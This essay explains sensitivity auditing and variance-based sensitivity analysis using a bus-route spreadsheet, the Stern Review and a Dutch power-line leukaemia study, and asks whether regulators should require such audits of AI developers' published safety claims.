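# Should AI regulation require sensitivity audits of developers' safety claims?

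## What a sensitivity audit is, and why one might be asked of AI developers

Sensitivity auditing is a procedure for challenging a mathematical model that a public body relies on to make policy. An auditor checks how much the model's answer depends on uncertain numbers, then examines the assumptions behind those numbers, the interests of the people who produced them and how those people framed the question. Researchers at and around the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, developed it in the early 2010s for subjects like climate economics and environmental risk, not for artificial intelligence.

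The companies that build the most capable AI systems now publish long documents concluding that the risk from those systems is acceptably low. What could someone outside these companies demand to see, vary to test that conclusion, or dispute? One possible answer is to legally require an adapted form of the sensitivity audit. Whether that is a good idea depends a lot on what the audit involves.

### Four terms and a bus route

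A policy model is a mathematical model used to choose or defend a public decision. It can be as small as a spreadsheet. Suppose a town council is considering a new bus route to the hospital, and an official builds a spreadsheet to find out whether the route would pay for itself. The official assumes 200 passengers a day, each paying £2, on 300 days a year, which brings in £120,000. Running the buses costs £100,000. The spreadsheet shows a surplus of £20,000, so the council is inclined to go ahead.

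The figure of 200 passengers is only an estimate. In an uncertainty analysis, the analyst runs the model over the plausible ranges of its inputs to see how widely the result varies. If daily passengers could number from 120 to 260, and the buses could cost from £90,000 to £120,000 to run, the yearly result could be anything from a loss of £48,000 to a surplus of £66,000. *Sensitivity auditing* (Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2023), a chapter of an Oxford University Press book on modelling and politics, describes a fuller version in which each input also gets a probability distribution. The council could then calculate how likely a loss is.

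Sensitivity analysis means working out which uncertain inputs cause most of that variation. Here it is the number of passengers. Going from the bottom of its range to the top changes the result by £84,000, against £30,000 for the running cost, so the council would learn more from a passenger survey than from a second quote for diesel. Knowing which inputs matter most can also change what people argue about. *When All Models Are Wrong* (Saltelli and Funtowicz, 2014, *Issues in Science and Technology*) gives the example of a model that predicts how many jobs a policy will create. If most of the uncertainty comes from the discount factor (the rate at which the model marks down future costs and benefits), experts can argue about that before anyone starts quoting the number of jobs.

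A sensitivity audit reviews how an analysis got from its question to its conclusion, including its numbers, hidden assumptions, framing and the interests involved. Someone auditing the bus spreadsheet would still want the ranges, but they might also notice that the official had counted every passenger as a new one. If 60 of the 200 would switch from a route the council already runs, the town loses £36,000 in fares on that route, and the £20,000 surplus becomes a £16,000 loss. Varying the inputs would not have revealed this, because the spreadsheet has no cell for passengers who switch. The auditor might then ask about the figure of 200 and learn that it came from the bus company that hopes to win the contract. They might also ask why the council made "does it pay for itself?" the test when residents had been complaining about missed hospital appointments.

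The word "audit" is deliberate. In the *Issues in Science and Technology* article, Saltelli and Funtowicz compare the exercise to a tax audit, because it comes after the modellers have finished and is meant to keep them honest in front of policymakers and the public, not to improve the model. Lo Piano and colleagues say that modellers can also use the method while they build, to arrive at something they can defend. The difference matters more for a law than for a research group, since a checklist that a company runs on itself gives outsiders much less assurance than an inspection does.

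### Where the method came from

The thinking behind the audit predates it by about two decades. In *Science for the Post-Normal Age*, Funtowicz and Ravetz (1993) wrote about environmental problems in which "facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high and decisions urgent". They called the science suited to such problems post-normal, a play on "normal science", Thomas Kuhn's term for the routine puzzle-solving between scientific revolutions.

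Funtowicz and Ravetz place problems on two scales. Systems uncertainties concern how well anyone can understand or manage the problem, and decision stakes cover the costs, benefits and value commitments of everyone involved. When both are low, ordinary applied science is enough. As either rises, the problem needs the kind of personal judgement that a doctor or an engineer exercises. When either is very high, they argue, expert technique can't settle the matter alone. In a later short guide, Funtowicz gives sea-level rise and COVID-19 as examples. Scientists still have to do the ordinary science in these cases, but it can't determine which towns to save from the sea.

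Funtowicz and Ravetz were especially critical of computer models. The inputs may be guesses collected from experts. A standard software package with its parameters adjusted to fit may take the place of a theory, and the only test of the output may be a comparison with other equally untestable models.

Their remedy is an extended peer community, in which everyone with relevant knowledge or a stake helps judge the evidence, whether or not they have credentials. Funtowicz grants the objection that people with a stake are biased, but replies that specialists have biases too and often lack practical knowledge, while people close to the problem may know which data are good. A commenter on the guide also complained that the name "post-normal" sounds like a claim to replace normal science, and Funtowicz answered that it isn't meant to become a new normal.

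Sensitivity auditing turns this outlook into something closer to a procedure. Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira, van der Sluijs and Funtowicz (2012) set it out in *What do I make of your Latinorum?*, a preprint whose journal version followed in 2013. The title comes from Alessandro Manzoni's novel *The Betrothed*, where a young man asks what he is supposed to make of the Latin his parish priest is trying to confuse him with. The four think people sometimes use mathematical models to confuse others in the same way. One of their cases is the formula that banks used before 2008 to price bundles of mortgages. It relied on an estimate of how likely two borrowers were to default together, which analysts had based on a short period of rising house prices. Joint default therefore looked very unlikely until the housing bubble burst.

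The paper also makes the more technical criticism that modellers who do attempt a sensitivity analysis often do it badly. It borrows from Funtowicz and Ravetz's earlier system for labelling numbers, including a "pedigree" score for how well founded each number is.

### The seven rules

The method is a checklist. The names below follow Saltelli and colleagues, slightly shortened, and the explanations also draw on the later versions.

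1. Check against rhetorical use of mathematics: ask who owns the model, what the owner stands to gain, and whether the model is bigger than the job requires.
2. Adopt an "assumption hunting" attitude: write down what the modellers took for granted, including early choices they have since forgotten making.
3. Detect garbage in, garbage out: look for inputs whose uncertainty someone has shrunk, or inflated, to get a convenient answer.
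4. Find sensitive assumptions before they find you: do the analysis before publishing, because a critic who exposes a weak point first can discredit the whole model.
5. Aim for transparency: give outsiders enough to understand the analysis and, if possible, to repeat it.
6. Do the right sums: check that the model addresses the problem people actually have, and that the likely losers from the decision have not dropped out of it.
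7. Focus the analysis: vary all the uncertain inputs together, and concentrate on the one result that the policy rests on.

Programmers say "garbage in, garbage out" when bad data produce bad results. In Rule 3, the auditors use the phrase for something closer to misconduct, in which a modeller hides uncertainty about the inputs because an honest range would make the output useless. In the *Issues in Science and Technology* version, the rule becomes "detect pseudoscience", and the telltale sign is too much precision. Saltelli and Funtowicz give the example of a museum guard who says a fossil is 60 million and nine years old because he learned it was 60 million years old when he started the job nine years earlier.

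The wording of rule 7 has changed more than that of the other rules. In the original paper, Saltelli and colleagues tell the analyst to "focus the analysis" by doing one study of one target result, covering the whole chain of evidence. In the 2023 chapter, Lo Piano and colleagues call for "thorough, state-of-the-art" uncertainty and sensitivity analyses. Both versions rule out the common shortcut of changing one input while the rest stay fixed. If written into law, the first version would require a company to do a single analysis of its headline conclusion. The second would require whatever specialists currently regard as best practice, a more demanding but vaguer standard that could lead to years of legal dispute.

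Saltelli and colleagues call the list of rules a minimum of due diligence. They say that people who follow it carefully can still make major blunders, and they admit that an audit can itself address the wrong question. Lo Piano and colleagues add that the rules overlap and that auditors may apply them in any order.

The 2012 paper also presupposes that somebody has identified an extended peer community and involved it through citizens' juries, focus groups or long interviews, which a reader of the checklist alone could easily miss. It also assumes that the model is explained to participants in layers, with more technical detail for those who want it. A single consultant who only completes the seven-item checklist has not done the audit the paper intends.

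### From policy models to safety claims

A safety claim is a developer's statement that the risk from an AI system, or from its own practices, is acceptably low. The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for instance, has eight numbered claims about misalignment (roughly, AI systems acting against their developers' intentions), with verdicts such as "low" and "very unlikely". Anthropic raised its rating of the overall risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" after recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). An outsider would reasonably want to know what else could change these verdicts, and by how much.

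To find out, the outsider needs the claim to be both contestable and checkable. A claim is contestable if outsiders can see its grounds and the developer must answer their objections. It is checkable if outsiders can rerun or verify the evidence. The bus route becomes contestable when the council publishes its reasoning and has to reply to residents, and checkable when it also releases the passenger counts and the spreadsheet. Either can exist without the other. For example, a company could release a test that anyone can repeat, then ignore objections about what the test leaves out.

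Two recent reviews by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, show how the two differ in practice. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked solely from the company's internal version of the report. They could dispute the reasoning but had no underlying data with which to rerun the analysis. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review. It redacted nothing, which is to its credit, but a critic whose work the company can block needs its permission to contest the claim.

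For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had much more access. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was able to examine that evidence, but other outsiders have to rely on METR's account of it.

The case for extending the audit to AI rests on the similarity between a policy model and a safety claim. Both turn uncertain evidence into a verdict that others must live with. The people who produce the verdict usually have a stake in it, and a word like "surplus" or "low" leaves out most of the uncertainty they encountered. Funtowicz and Ravetz's four conditions also seem to fit AI, probably better than they fit a bus route. Nobody can directly observe how a system would behave in situations that tests haven't reproduced, people disagree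 about how much risk is worth running and for whose benefit, and companies make release decisions quickly.

On this view, the outsider facing the developer's claim could ask to see the test results and the assumptions behind them. They could ask someone to vary the test conditions, such as the number of attempts the system gets or the score that counts as dangerous. They could also dispute the developer's choice of which harms to count, and whose.

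Some AI researchers already use the term in a narrower sense. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) cite the 2013 paper and apply the idea to a language model's internal activity. They find a direction in that activity that corresponds to a concept such as gender, push the activity along it, and measure how much the output changes. In four simulated tasks, including credit scoring and college admissions, this often revealed substantial bias where tests that changed only the input text had found little.

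That makes checking easier, and it is a reason to give auditors access to more than a chat window. But the method is still mostly sensitivity analysis, and none of its six steps covers what the developer stands to gain from a good result. It also tests the AI system itself, whereas the counterpart of the council's spreadsheet is the developer's argument about the system. The analogy is weakest here, because a safety claim is often an argument with no equation in it.

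## Testing how far a conclusion depends on its numbers

A claim written in prose can still depend on numbers, and rules 3, 4 and 7 of the audit cover those numbers. The mathematics behind these rules is older than the audit, and the council's bus spreadsheet illustrates most of it.

### Running the spreadsheet thousands of times

The analyst starts by choosing one output, as rule 7 requires. For the council this is the yearly surplus, because the decision depends on it. The European Commission's *'Better regulation' toolbox* (2025), a handbook for officials who assess proposed laws, advises them to build the analysis around the problem, not the model, because different inputs to the same model can be influential when the question changes. In their 2012 paper, Saltelli and colleagues say that modellers with several scenarios, such as high and low growth, should treat the choice of scenario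 as one more input that varies with the rest, rather than present a separate analysis for each.

The next step is to list the uncertain inputs and give each a probability distribution. The council's official thought that there could be 120 to 260 passengers a day and that the buses could cost £90,000 to £120,000 a year. Suppose that every value in each range is equally likely and that the two inputs are independent. Distributions are harder to set in real cases. The European Commission calls this step crucial and warns that it may take significant resources, because analysts have to build the distributions from experiments, estimates, physical limits and expert opinion.

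A computer then picks a passenger number and a running cost at random, works out the surplus, and repeats this thousands of times. The average surplus is about £9,000, less than half of the official's £20,000, and about 39% of the runs end in a loss. The official's best guesses were both on the hopeful side of the ranges, which nobody could have seen from the single figure in the spreadsheet.

The council would presumably rather hear this from its own official than from an angry resident, and rule 4 is meant to make that happen. Saltelli and colleagues support the rule by quoting a commandment from Peter Kennedy's econometrics textbook, "Thou shall confess in the presence of sensitivity."

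Finally, the analyst works out how much each input contributes to the variance of the surplus. Variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean. Passenger numbers account for 89% of the surplus's variance and running costs for 11%.

### The first-order index and the total index

The 89% is a first-order sensitivity index. Its formula is:

S_i = V[E(Y | X_i)] / V(Y)

Y is the output, X_i is the input in question, and V stands for variance. E(Y | X_i) is the average output when X_i is fixed and everything else varies. For example, averaged over all the possible running costs, the route loses £15,000 with 150 passengers and makes £33,000 with 230. The index is the variance of these averages as the passenger number changes, as a share of the total variance.

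In words, it is the average fraction by which the variance would fall if we learned the true value of X_i. A perfect passenger survey would remove 89% of the variance in the council's result. *An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis* (Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to a measure that the statistician Karl Pearson proposed in 1905. The Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol' developed it into a full method in 1993.

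The total index covers what an input does in combination with others as well as what it does alone:

S_Ti = 1 − V[E(Y | all inputs but X_i)] / V(Y)

This time the analyst imagines knowing every input except X_i. The index is the share of the variance that would still be left, on average. In a model with only two independent inputs, the shares of the variance add up like this:

S_1 + S_2 + S_12 = 1

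S_12 is the share that arises only when the two inputs change together, which statisticians call an interaction. The total index of input 1 is S_1 + S_12. *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (Saltelli, 2017) gives the same breakdown for three inputs, which have an interaction for each pair and one for all three together. An input's total index is then the sum of every share that involves it.

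The council can use a high first-order index to decide where to spend its research money. If an input's total index is close to zero, the council can set that input anywhere in its range and stop arguing about it. In the bus spreadsheet the two indices are equal, because a given rise in running costs has the same effect on the result however many people travel. But this simple breakdown only works when the inputs are independent. If more passengers meant running more buses, costs and passenger numbers would rise together, and the analyst would need a more complicated method.

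### Why changing one input at a time is not enough

A one-at-a-time test changes one input and keeps the others fixed, usually at the analyst's best guess. A global sensitivity analysis varies all the uncertain inputs together. One-at-a-time tests are popular partly because they are easy to interpret. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues point out in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (2019) that if only one input moved, any change in the result must have come from it. A one-at-a-time test works for the bus spreadsheet because an extra daily passenger adds £600 a year whatever the buses cost.

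Varying one input at a time stops working when inputs multiply each other. Take Y = X1 × X2, where each input is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. If the analyst starts with both inputs at 0 and moves either one across its whole range, the other is still 0, so Y stays at 0. The analyst would report that neither input matters, although Y can be anything from −1 to 1.

For any fixed value of X1, the positive and negative values of X2 cancel out and Y averages 0. Since that average never changes, V[E(Y | X1)] is 0. Dividing it by the variance of Y, which is 1/9, gives X1 a first-order index of 0. By the same reasoning, the first-order index of X2 is also 0. The total index of X1 is 1 minus the share of the variance that X2 explains alone. That share is 0, so the total index is 1, and so is the total index of X2. All of the variance comes from the two inputs acting together. The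 total indices add up to 2 because each includes the same joint effect.

A gas leak and a spark interact in roughly this way. Either may do little harm alone, so an engineer who tests each without the other would conclude that the building is safe. Saltelli warns that one-at-a-time tests can miss the conditions for an accident, such as a runaway reaction in a chemical reactor. The example also shows that varying all the inputs together isn't enough if the analyst then reports only first-order indices, which are zero here.

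The result also depends on the starting point. Moving X1 across its range changes Y by 0.2 when X2 is fixed at 0.1, but by 1.8 when X2 is fixed at 0.9. An analyst who wanted X1 to look harmless could fix X2 at 0.1.

In *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, Saltelli and Annoni (2010) use geometry to argue against tests that vary one input at a time. If a model has three inputs, each combination of values is a point in a cube. A one-at-a-time test starts at the centre and moves straight towards each face, so it never gets near a corner, where several inputs are extreme at once. All its points lie within the largest sphere that fits in the cube, a sphere that takes up about half the cube's volume. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere fills only about 0.25% of the equivalent cube, and the test covers just ten straight lines through that sphere.

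That figure somewhat overstates the problem, because a few thousand random runs would also leave nearly all of a ten-dimensional cube untried. But random runs are spread throughout the cube, so they might reveal odd behaviour away from the centre. The simple test is fine if the result changes steadily and the inputs don't interact. Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues (2021), in *The future of sensitivity analysis*, accept that tests around a single point are appropriate in very specific circumstances, but say that researchers use them much more widely. An analyst often can't tell whether a complicated model meets the conditions without running the global analysis.

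Global analysis can require thousands of runs, which is impractical for a large model that may take days to run once. The European Commission suggests using an emulator, a simpler model that imitates the full one. Unusual combinations of inputs can also make a model crash. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues see that as an advantage, because the crash usually exposes a bug that would otherwise have stayed in the code.

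### What a decision-maker learns

The European Commission illustrates the whole procedure with an imaginary chemical plant. A model estimates what an accident would cost, including damage across the border. Its uncertain inputs include the number of people nearby, the radius of the explosion or fire, and the medical costs per person. After about a thousand runs, the analysts are 95% confident that the cost would be between €2bn and €20bn. The stock of flammable material accounts for 38% of the variance and engineering variables for 15%. Wind speed and direction account for most of the rest.

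This result is much more useful to a regulator than a single estimate, such as €8bn. The regulator can use the plant's permit to limit its flammable stock. The result is also a reason to check which towns lie downwind before approving the site.

If the 38% is a first-order share, knowing the exact size of the stock would reduce the variance of the cost estimates by 38% on average. Variance uses squared distances, so the typical spread of the estimates would shrink by only about a fifth. The 38% doesn't mean that removing the stock would cut the cost by that much. Fixing the stock at a high level would make the cost more predictable but the accident worse. The model estimates the damage if an accident happens, so even a perfect analysis of it wouldn't give the regulator the probability of an accident.

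Variance may not be the right thing to measure. A regulator might care much more about the few runs in which the cost exceeds €15bn than about the overall spread. Razavi and colleagues describe methods for this, including one that separates runs by whether the output crosses a threshold and then compares their inputs. Other methods use the whole distribution of results. Having several methods helps an honest analyst, but Saltelli worries that with so many measures people can pick one arbitrarily. He wants clear arguments about which measure to use and why. Anyone drafting a legal duty would have the same problem, because a developer could choose whichever measure made its weakest assumption look unimportant.

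### Shrinking the uncertainty, or inflating it

All of these calculations depend on the input ranges. Lo Piano and colleagues note that the analyst has to decide which inputs count as uncertain, how wide their ranges are and what distributions they follow. Rule 3 exists because the analyst could use any of these decisions to rig the result.

Suppose the bus company wants the contract and supplies the ranges. It might say that there will be 190 to 210 passengers a day and that the buses will cost £98,000 to £102,000. Every run then ends in a surplus of between £12,000 and £28,000. A taxi firm that wants to stop the route could instead say that there might be anywhere from 20 to 400 passengers a day. With the official's original cost range, the result could then be anything from a loss of £108,000 to a surplus of £150,000, so the taxi firm can tell the council that the evidence is too unclear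 to act on. Both companies could produce these results while following the sampling procedure perfectly.

Saltelli sees a temptation to understate uncertainty in cost-benefit studies, where a client doesn't want to hear that a project might produce either a large loss or a large gain. People who hope to deter regulation have a reason to exaggerate uncertainty, and have sometimes done so.

The economist Edward Leamer proposed a test that detects both tricks. In a 1990 passage quoted by Saltelli and colleagues, he says a conclusion is sturdy only if the set of assumptions is "wide enough to be credible" and the resulting range of answers is "narrow enough to be useful". The bus company's analysis fails the first condition. The taxi firm's fails the second, and its range of passenger numbers probably isn't credible either. The official's analysis uses credible ranges but leaves a 39% chance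 of a loss, so the council can't yet call the surplus a sturdy conclusion. It can pay for a passenger survey or admit that it's taking a risk.

Leamer's test still requires someone to judge what is credible and what is useful. I don't think a formula could replace that judgement, but the test makes people defend the width of their ranges, which they don't have to do when they report a single number.

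The blog post *Whether environmental modellers are wrong* objects to the suspicious tone of such criticism. A modeller who assesses only part of the uncertainty may lack computing power, time or statistical training. Persuading modellers to widen their ranges can already take tact, and accusing them of bad motives won't help. This seems right to me, and it matters for writing rules. An auditor can ask where a range came from, and reject it if there is no good answer, without having to prove the modeller's motives.

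The safety model for Yucca Mountain, the proposed American nuclear waste store in Nevada, shows that an assumed range can be badly wrong even if the modellers act in good faith. The model had 286 sub-models. As Saltelli and colleagues recount, the modellers assumed that water would seep down through the rock at between 0.02 and 1 millimetre a year. Researchers then found a chlorine isotope from atomic bomb tests at the depth of the store, which implied a speed of about 3 metres a year, 3,000 times the top of the range. The model treated the rock as uniform, but cracks may have been carrying the water. An analyst who sampled only within the assumed range would never have tested a speed close to the one the isotope implied.

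### The dispute over the Stern Review

The best-known argument about these methods concerns the Stern Review, a 2006 report on the economics of climate change, led by the economist Nicholas Stern for the British government. According to *Some Economics of 'Dangerous' Climate Change*, the review's headline result was that unchecked climate change would do as much harm as an immediate and permanent 5–20% loss in the world's average consumption per person. Its main policy conclusion was that strong and urgent action would cost less than the damage it avoided.

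Much of the damage lies far in the future, so the answer depends heavily on the discount rate. The European Commission gives p + e × g as a standard formula for the rate that a society might use. Here p is the pure rate of time preference, which is how much less people count future harm simply because it is in the future. The term e reflects how much less an extra pound is worth to people as they get richer, and g is the growth rate of consumption per person.

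The economist John Quiggin, blogging as John Q, wrote in *Sensitivity analysis* (2006) that varying the Stern Review's parameters quickly shows that p, the pure rate of time preference, is the crucial one. Stern had set it close to zero. Suppose that consumption grows by 2% a year and that e, the elasticity of marginal utility, is 1. If p is zero, the discount rate is 2%, and £1 million of damage a century from now counts as about £138,000 today. If p is 3%, the discount rate is 5%, and the same damage counts as about £7,600, roughly one-eighteenth as much.

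Saltelli and d'Hombres criticised both sides in 2010. According to the 2012 paper, they argued that neither Stern's team nor its opponents had done a proper sensitivity analysis that varied the inputs together. Both sides had taken very uncertain numbers, such as discount rates, at face value in a cost-benefit analysis extending two centuries ahead. Both therefore appeared to be using models to promote positions they already held.

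The complaint about method is strong because the inputs in this case clearly interact. Raising the discount rate from 2% to 5% reduces the present value of £1 million of damage ten years away from about £820,000 to £614,000. If the damage is a hundred years away, the same increase divides its present value by 18. Someone who tests the discount rate with a short time horizon, and then the time horizon with a high discount rate, will underestimate their combined effect.

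Stern's team had replied to earlier critics by then. Dietz, Hope, Stern and colleagues (2007) defended the review's basic conclusion and argued that most people would consider it unethical to give little weight to what happens beyond the next few decades. Dietz and Stern (2008) warned against resting conclusions on strong assumptions about a model's structure. *Some Economics of 'Dangerous' Climate Change* also argued that risk and uncertainty can matter as much as discounting, and that readers shouldn't take the estimates literally.

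These replies answer part of the later criticism. The pure rate of time preference is largely an ethical choice, not an unknown fact like the number of bus passengers, and averaging over everyone's ethics doesn't produce a neutral answer. An analyst can show what follows from each value of p, but people have to argue about which value is right. The replies are less convincing on the numbers. If the estimates shouldn't be taken literally, "5–20%" was a risky headline, because most readers were bound to take it that way.

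Saltelli goes further in his 2017 paper, concluding that estimates of the cost of climate change are too uncertain to be useful for deciding policy, though he grants that people may feel a moral duty to the planet to reach a particular conclusion. I think this is too strong. A wide range of possible damage can be a good reason to act, just as people insure their houses without knowing what a fire would cost. Whether a range is "narrow enough to be useful" depends on the decision. A range that runs from serious harm to catastrophe may be enough to justify cutting emissions, even if it's far too wide for setting a precise carbon tax.

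### How good published analyses are

If experts on one of the most prominent economic reports of the century could be accused of testing their numbers badly, ordinary practice may well be worse. To find out, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues searched for articles from 2012 to 2017 on models, uncertainty and sensitivity analysis, and took the twenty most cited in each of 19 fields. They reviewed 324 papers and kept 280. Of these, 41% used global methods and 34% used one-at-a-time tests. In the remaining 25%, the method was unclear or there was no sensitivity analysis.

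The share they judge inadequate is less certain. Their abstract gives 42% and their conclusion "up to 65%". They also give a figure of just over 20% on the most generous reading, which assumes that every model that might be linear is linear, so that a one-at-a-time test would be good enough. The result therefore depends considerably on what is assumed about linearity. The reviewers could confirm that a model was linear in fewer than one paper in ten. Even the lowest figure is bad for highly cited papers, though, because other researchers copy them.

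More than 70% of the papers in immunology and microbiology used global methods, compared with about 10% in pharmacology and toxicology. Medical researchers often ran thousands of random simulations to measure the overall uncertainty, then went back to changing one input at a time to find its causes. Plotting the simulated results they already had against each input would have been a better way to rank the inputs roughly by their influence.

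Several of the reviewers have spent years promoting global methods, and they did the grading themselves, so a sceptic might want someone else to repeat it. That is possible because they published their scores and notes. The sample also includes only academic papers, and government models could be better or worse.

A more recent count by Tarantola and colleagues covers far more documents in much less detail. They searched for publications up to 2022 and found 16,513 on sensitivity analysis, of which roughly a fifth used global methods. They relied on keywords and didn't read each paper, so they probably missed authors who used a simple global method without calling it one. Their figure can't show that practice has got worse since the 2019 review, but it gives little sign that practice has improved much either. *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016), a news item from the Autonomous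 University of Barcelona, reported Saltelli's earlier finding that 96% of published analyses were erroneous. I wouldn't put much weight on any one of these percentages, but in every count, weak tests were common among people who publish on the subject.

A law requiring AI developers to "carry out a sensitivity analysis" would achieve very little. A company could change one number at a time, report that its safety claim held after each change, and truthfully say that it had followed common scientific practice. To be useful, the law would need to require developers to vary their uncertain inputs together and explain where each input's range came from.

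## Finding hidden assumptions and questioning the framing

An analyst can vary every input together, justify every range and still get the wrong answer, because random sampling only explores what the model contains. More runs of the bus spreadsheet would not have revealed the £36,000 in fares lost on the council's other route; somebody had to ask where the passengers were coming from. Rules 1, 2, 5 and 6 of the audit cover such questions, which need people and documents more than computing power.

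Rule 1, on the rhetorical use of mathematics, partly concerns model size. Lo Piano and colleagues point out that larger models carry more authority and discourage criticism. Larger models also give their owners more settings to adjust. Saltelli and colleagues quote a 1981 warning from Hornberger and Spear that a complex simulation "can be made to produce virtually any desired behaviour". They follow it with a joke from a Douglas Adams novel about a program that constructs a plausible argument for whatever decision the user wants. An auditor can ask whether a smaller model would have been enough, and what evidence supports the extra parts.

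Rule 5 is to be transparent, and modellers who ignore it may find that nobody accepts their results. In slides for a 2011 seminar at the European Commission, Saltelli gives the example of the International Food Policy Research Institute. The institute had raised about $460,000 for modelling meant to help policymakers, but Greenpeace objected that the models weren't transparent.

Rule 6 is about doing the right sums. Analysts tend to fail at this by studying the uncertainties they have tools for, which are often the least relevant. Jeroen van der Sluijs, who co-wrote the 2012 paper, calls this "lampposting", after the drunk who drops his keys in the garden but looks for them under a street lamp because the light is better there.

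Rule 2, assumption hunting, has the most developed procedure. The other questions tend to come up while people are carrying it out.

### Listing, ranking and scoring the assumptions

Much of the procedure comes from the Netherlands, where it followed a public scandal over environmental modelling. In 1999 Hans de Kwaadsteniet, an employee of the National Institute for Public Health and the Environment (RIVM), accused the institute of deceiving the public with studies based on poorly validated models and hardly any measurements. *A method for the analysis of assumptions in assessments* (Kloprogge, van der Sluijs and Petersen, 2005) set out a way to examine the assumptions in such studies.

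Analysts start by reconstructing the calculation from documents and interviews. They list each assumption and check whether it implies others that nobody has stated. Other experts, and ideally people affected by the decision, then correct the list and add to it.

Next, the participants rank the assumptions by their influence on the result. A full sensitivity analysis would be the best way to do this, but testing a different assumption can mean building a new model. Participants therefore usually estimate the influence themselves, and the organisers combine their rankings.

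They then score how well founded each of the top assumptions is, using a pedigree matrix, a table that attaches numbers to agreed descriptions. Kloprogge and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 2 and found it too coarse. A later Dutch study of power lines used the version below, in which scores of 1 and 3 fall between the descriptions shown.

| Criterion | Score 4 | Score 2 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
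| Limits on time, data or money | Had no effect on the choice | Had a moderate effect | Completely shaped the choice |
| Plausibility | Very plausible | Acceptable | Fictional or speculative |
| Alternative assumptions | None available | A small number | A very wide choice |
| Agreement among experts | Complete | Competing schools | Low, controversial |
| Agreement among stakeholders | Complete | Competing perspectives | Controversial |
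| Sensitivity to the analyst's views and interests | None | Moderate | Very high |

The official's assumption that every bus passenger is new would rate poorly here. It isn't very plausible, since some people must already be getting to the hospital by other means, and an official with more time to work on the spreadsheet would probably have assumed something else.

A low score means the analyst had a lot of room to choose. The choice may have reflected politics, but it could equally have come from professional training, a preferred method or a deadline. Kloprogge and colleagues stress that the scores measure only this room for judgement. Nobody can reconstruct what swayed the analyst, who may not know either.

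One criterion is easy to game because it gives an assumption full marks for having no alternatives. Analysts who never looked for any could honestly report that they knew of none, which is a good reason to have outsiders do some of the scoring.

The organisers then plot each assumption's pedigree score against its influence. Assumptions that are both weak and influential fall in what Kloprogge and colleagues call the danger zone, and the analysts should revisit them. They can replace an assumption, run the calculation with several alternatives, or at least test how much the result depends on it. Finally, they publish the main assumptions, the weak ones, the alternatives and the reasons for each choice. Kloprogge and colleagues compare this to the leaflet in a packet of medicine.

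They tried most of the method on two figures from a national environmental report: the change in the length of the growing season, and the deaths and emergency hospital admissions caused by ozone. Experts found 23 assumptions behind the first and 24 behind the second. One weak link in the ozone figure was the assumption that background ozone levels around the world would stay constant. A more surprising weak link was the assumption that the length of the growing season was relevant to report. This question about framing came up because someone had listed the choice of indicator among the assumptions.

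### Five labels for a number

Pedigree scores come from NUSAP, a notation that Funtowicz and Ravetz introduced in 1990 to show how far a number can be trusted. The name stands for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree.

Saltelli and colleagues use the example of a claim that the average temperature of the northern hemisphere in the year 1300 was 14.1°C. The numeral is 14.1 and the unit is degrees Celsius. Funtowicz notes that a unit of money may also include a date, because a pound in 1990 bought more than a pound does now. The spread is the margin of error, which might be a plus-or-minus figure, a percentage or a phrase like "within a factor of two". The assessment is a short overall judgement, such as "optimistic".

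The pedigree describes how people produced the number. There were no thermometers in 1300, so people scoring a temperature estimate for that year would ask how closely a proxy such as tree-ring width tracks temperature, how much direct evidence there is, how rigorous the method was, and whether anyone has compared the result with independent measurements. The criteria change with the kind of information. Funtowicz and Ravetz's original matrix, for research findings in general, includes a score for consensus among colleagues, with the top mark for results that "all but cranks" accept.

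A commenter on Funtowicz's guide objected that people will fight over NUSAP ratings just as they fight over the science, since they often disagree most about the degree of uncertainty. Lo Piano and colleagues say that the scores matter less than the chance to reflect on what a number is worth. That is a good answer for a workshop but less helpful to a regulator, who may have to defend a decision in court and can't simply say that the discussion was valuable. A law that used pedigree scores would do better to require developers to publish them with reasons than to set a pass mark.

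### The Dutch power-line study

In 2000 the Dutch Health Council, which advises the government, reported a fairly consistent association between childhood leukaemia and living near overhead power lines. The environment ministry asked RIVM how many cases the lines would account for if they were the cause. Van der Plas, Houthuijs and colleagues (2001), in *Magnetische velden van hoogspanningslijnen en leukemie bij kinderen*, estimated the number through a chain of calculations, which RIVM updated in 2003.

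RIVM's researchers estimated how far magnetic fields of various strengths extend from the power lines and counted the homes in each zone. From the number of homes they estimated the number of residents, and then the number of children, at 0.49 per home. They then applied the relative risk of leukaemia for each field strength, taken from two international analyses. Relative risk is how many times more likely the disease is among exposed children. The result was 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases a year, in a country with about 110 in total.

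A Dutch information platform on electromagnetic fields commissioned and published a review of this figure by Utrecht University. The review, *Onzekerheden en aannames in kwantitatieve analyse gezondheidsrisico van hoogspanningslijnen* (de Jong, Wardekker and van der Sluijs, 2010), found 35 assumptions, 28 of which came before RIVM's calculation began. Workshop participants picked the most influential ones and scored eight of them. The table gives the median scores, in the group's ranking order. Under "influence", 0 means an important effect on the final number and 4 means little or none.

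| Assumption | Pedigree (4 = well founded) | Influence (0 = strongest) |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic fields from power lines cause childhood leukaemia | 1.5 | 0 |
| Power lines are the main reason why some children are more exposed than others | 3 | 0.5 |
| The long-term average exposure is what does the harm | 0.5 | 0 |
| There is a threshold for harm | 0.5 | 0 |
| The current in the year before diagnosis is typical of the time when the disease developed | 3 | 3.5 |
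| Field strength and length of stay together determine the dose | 1 | 0 |
| The estimated widths of the zones are correct | 1.5 | 0 |
| Other factors have little or no effect on the association | 1.5 | 1 |

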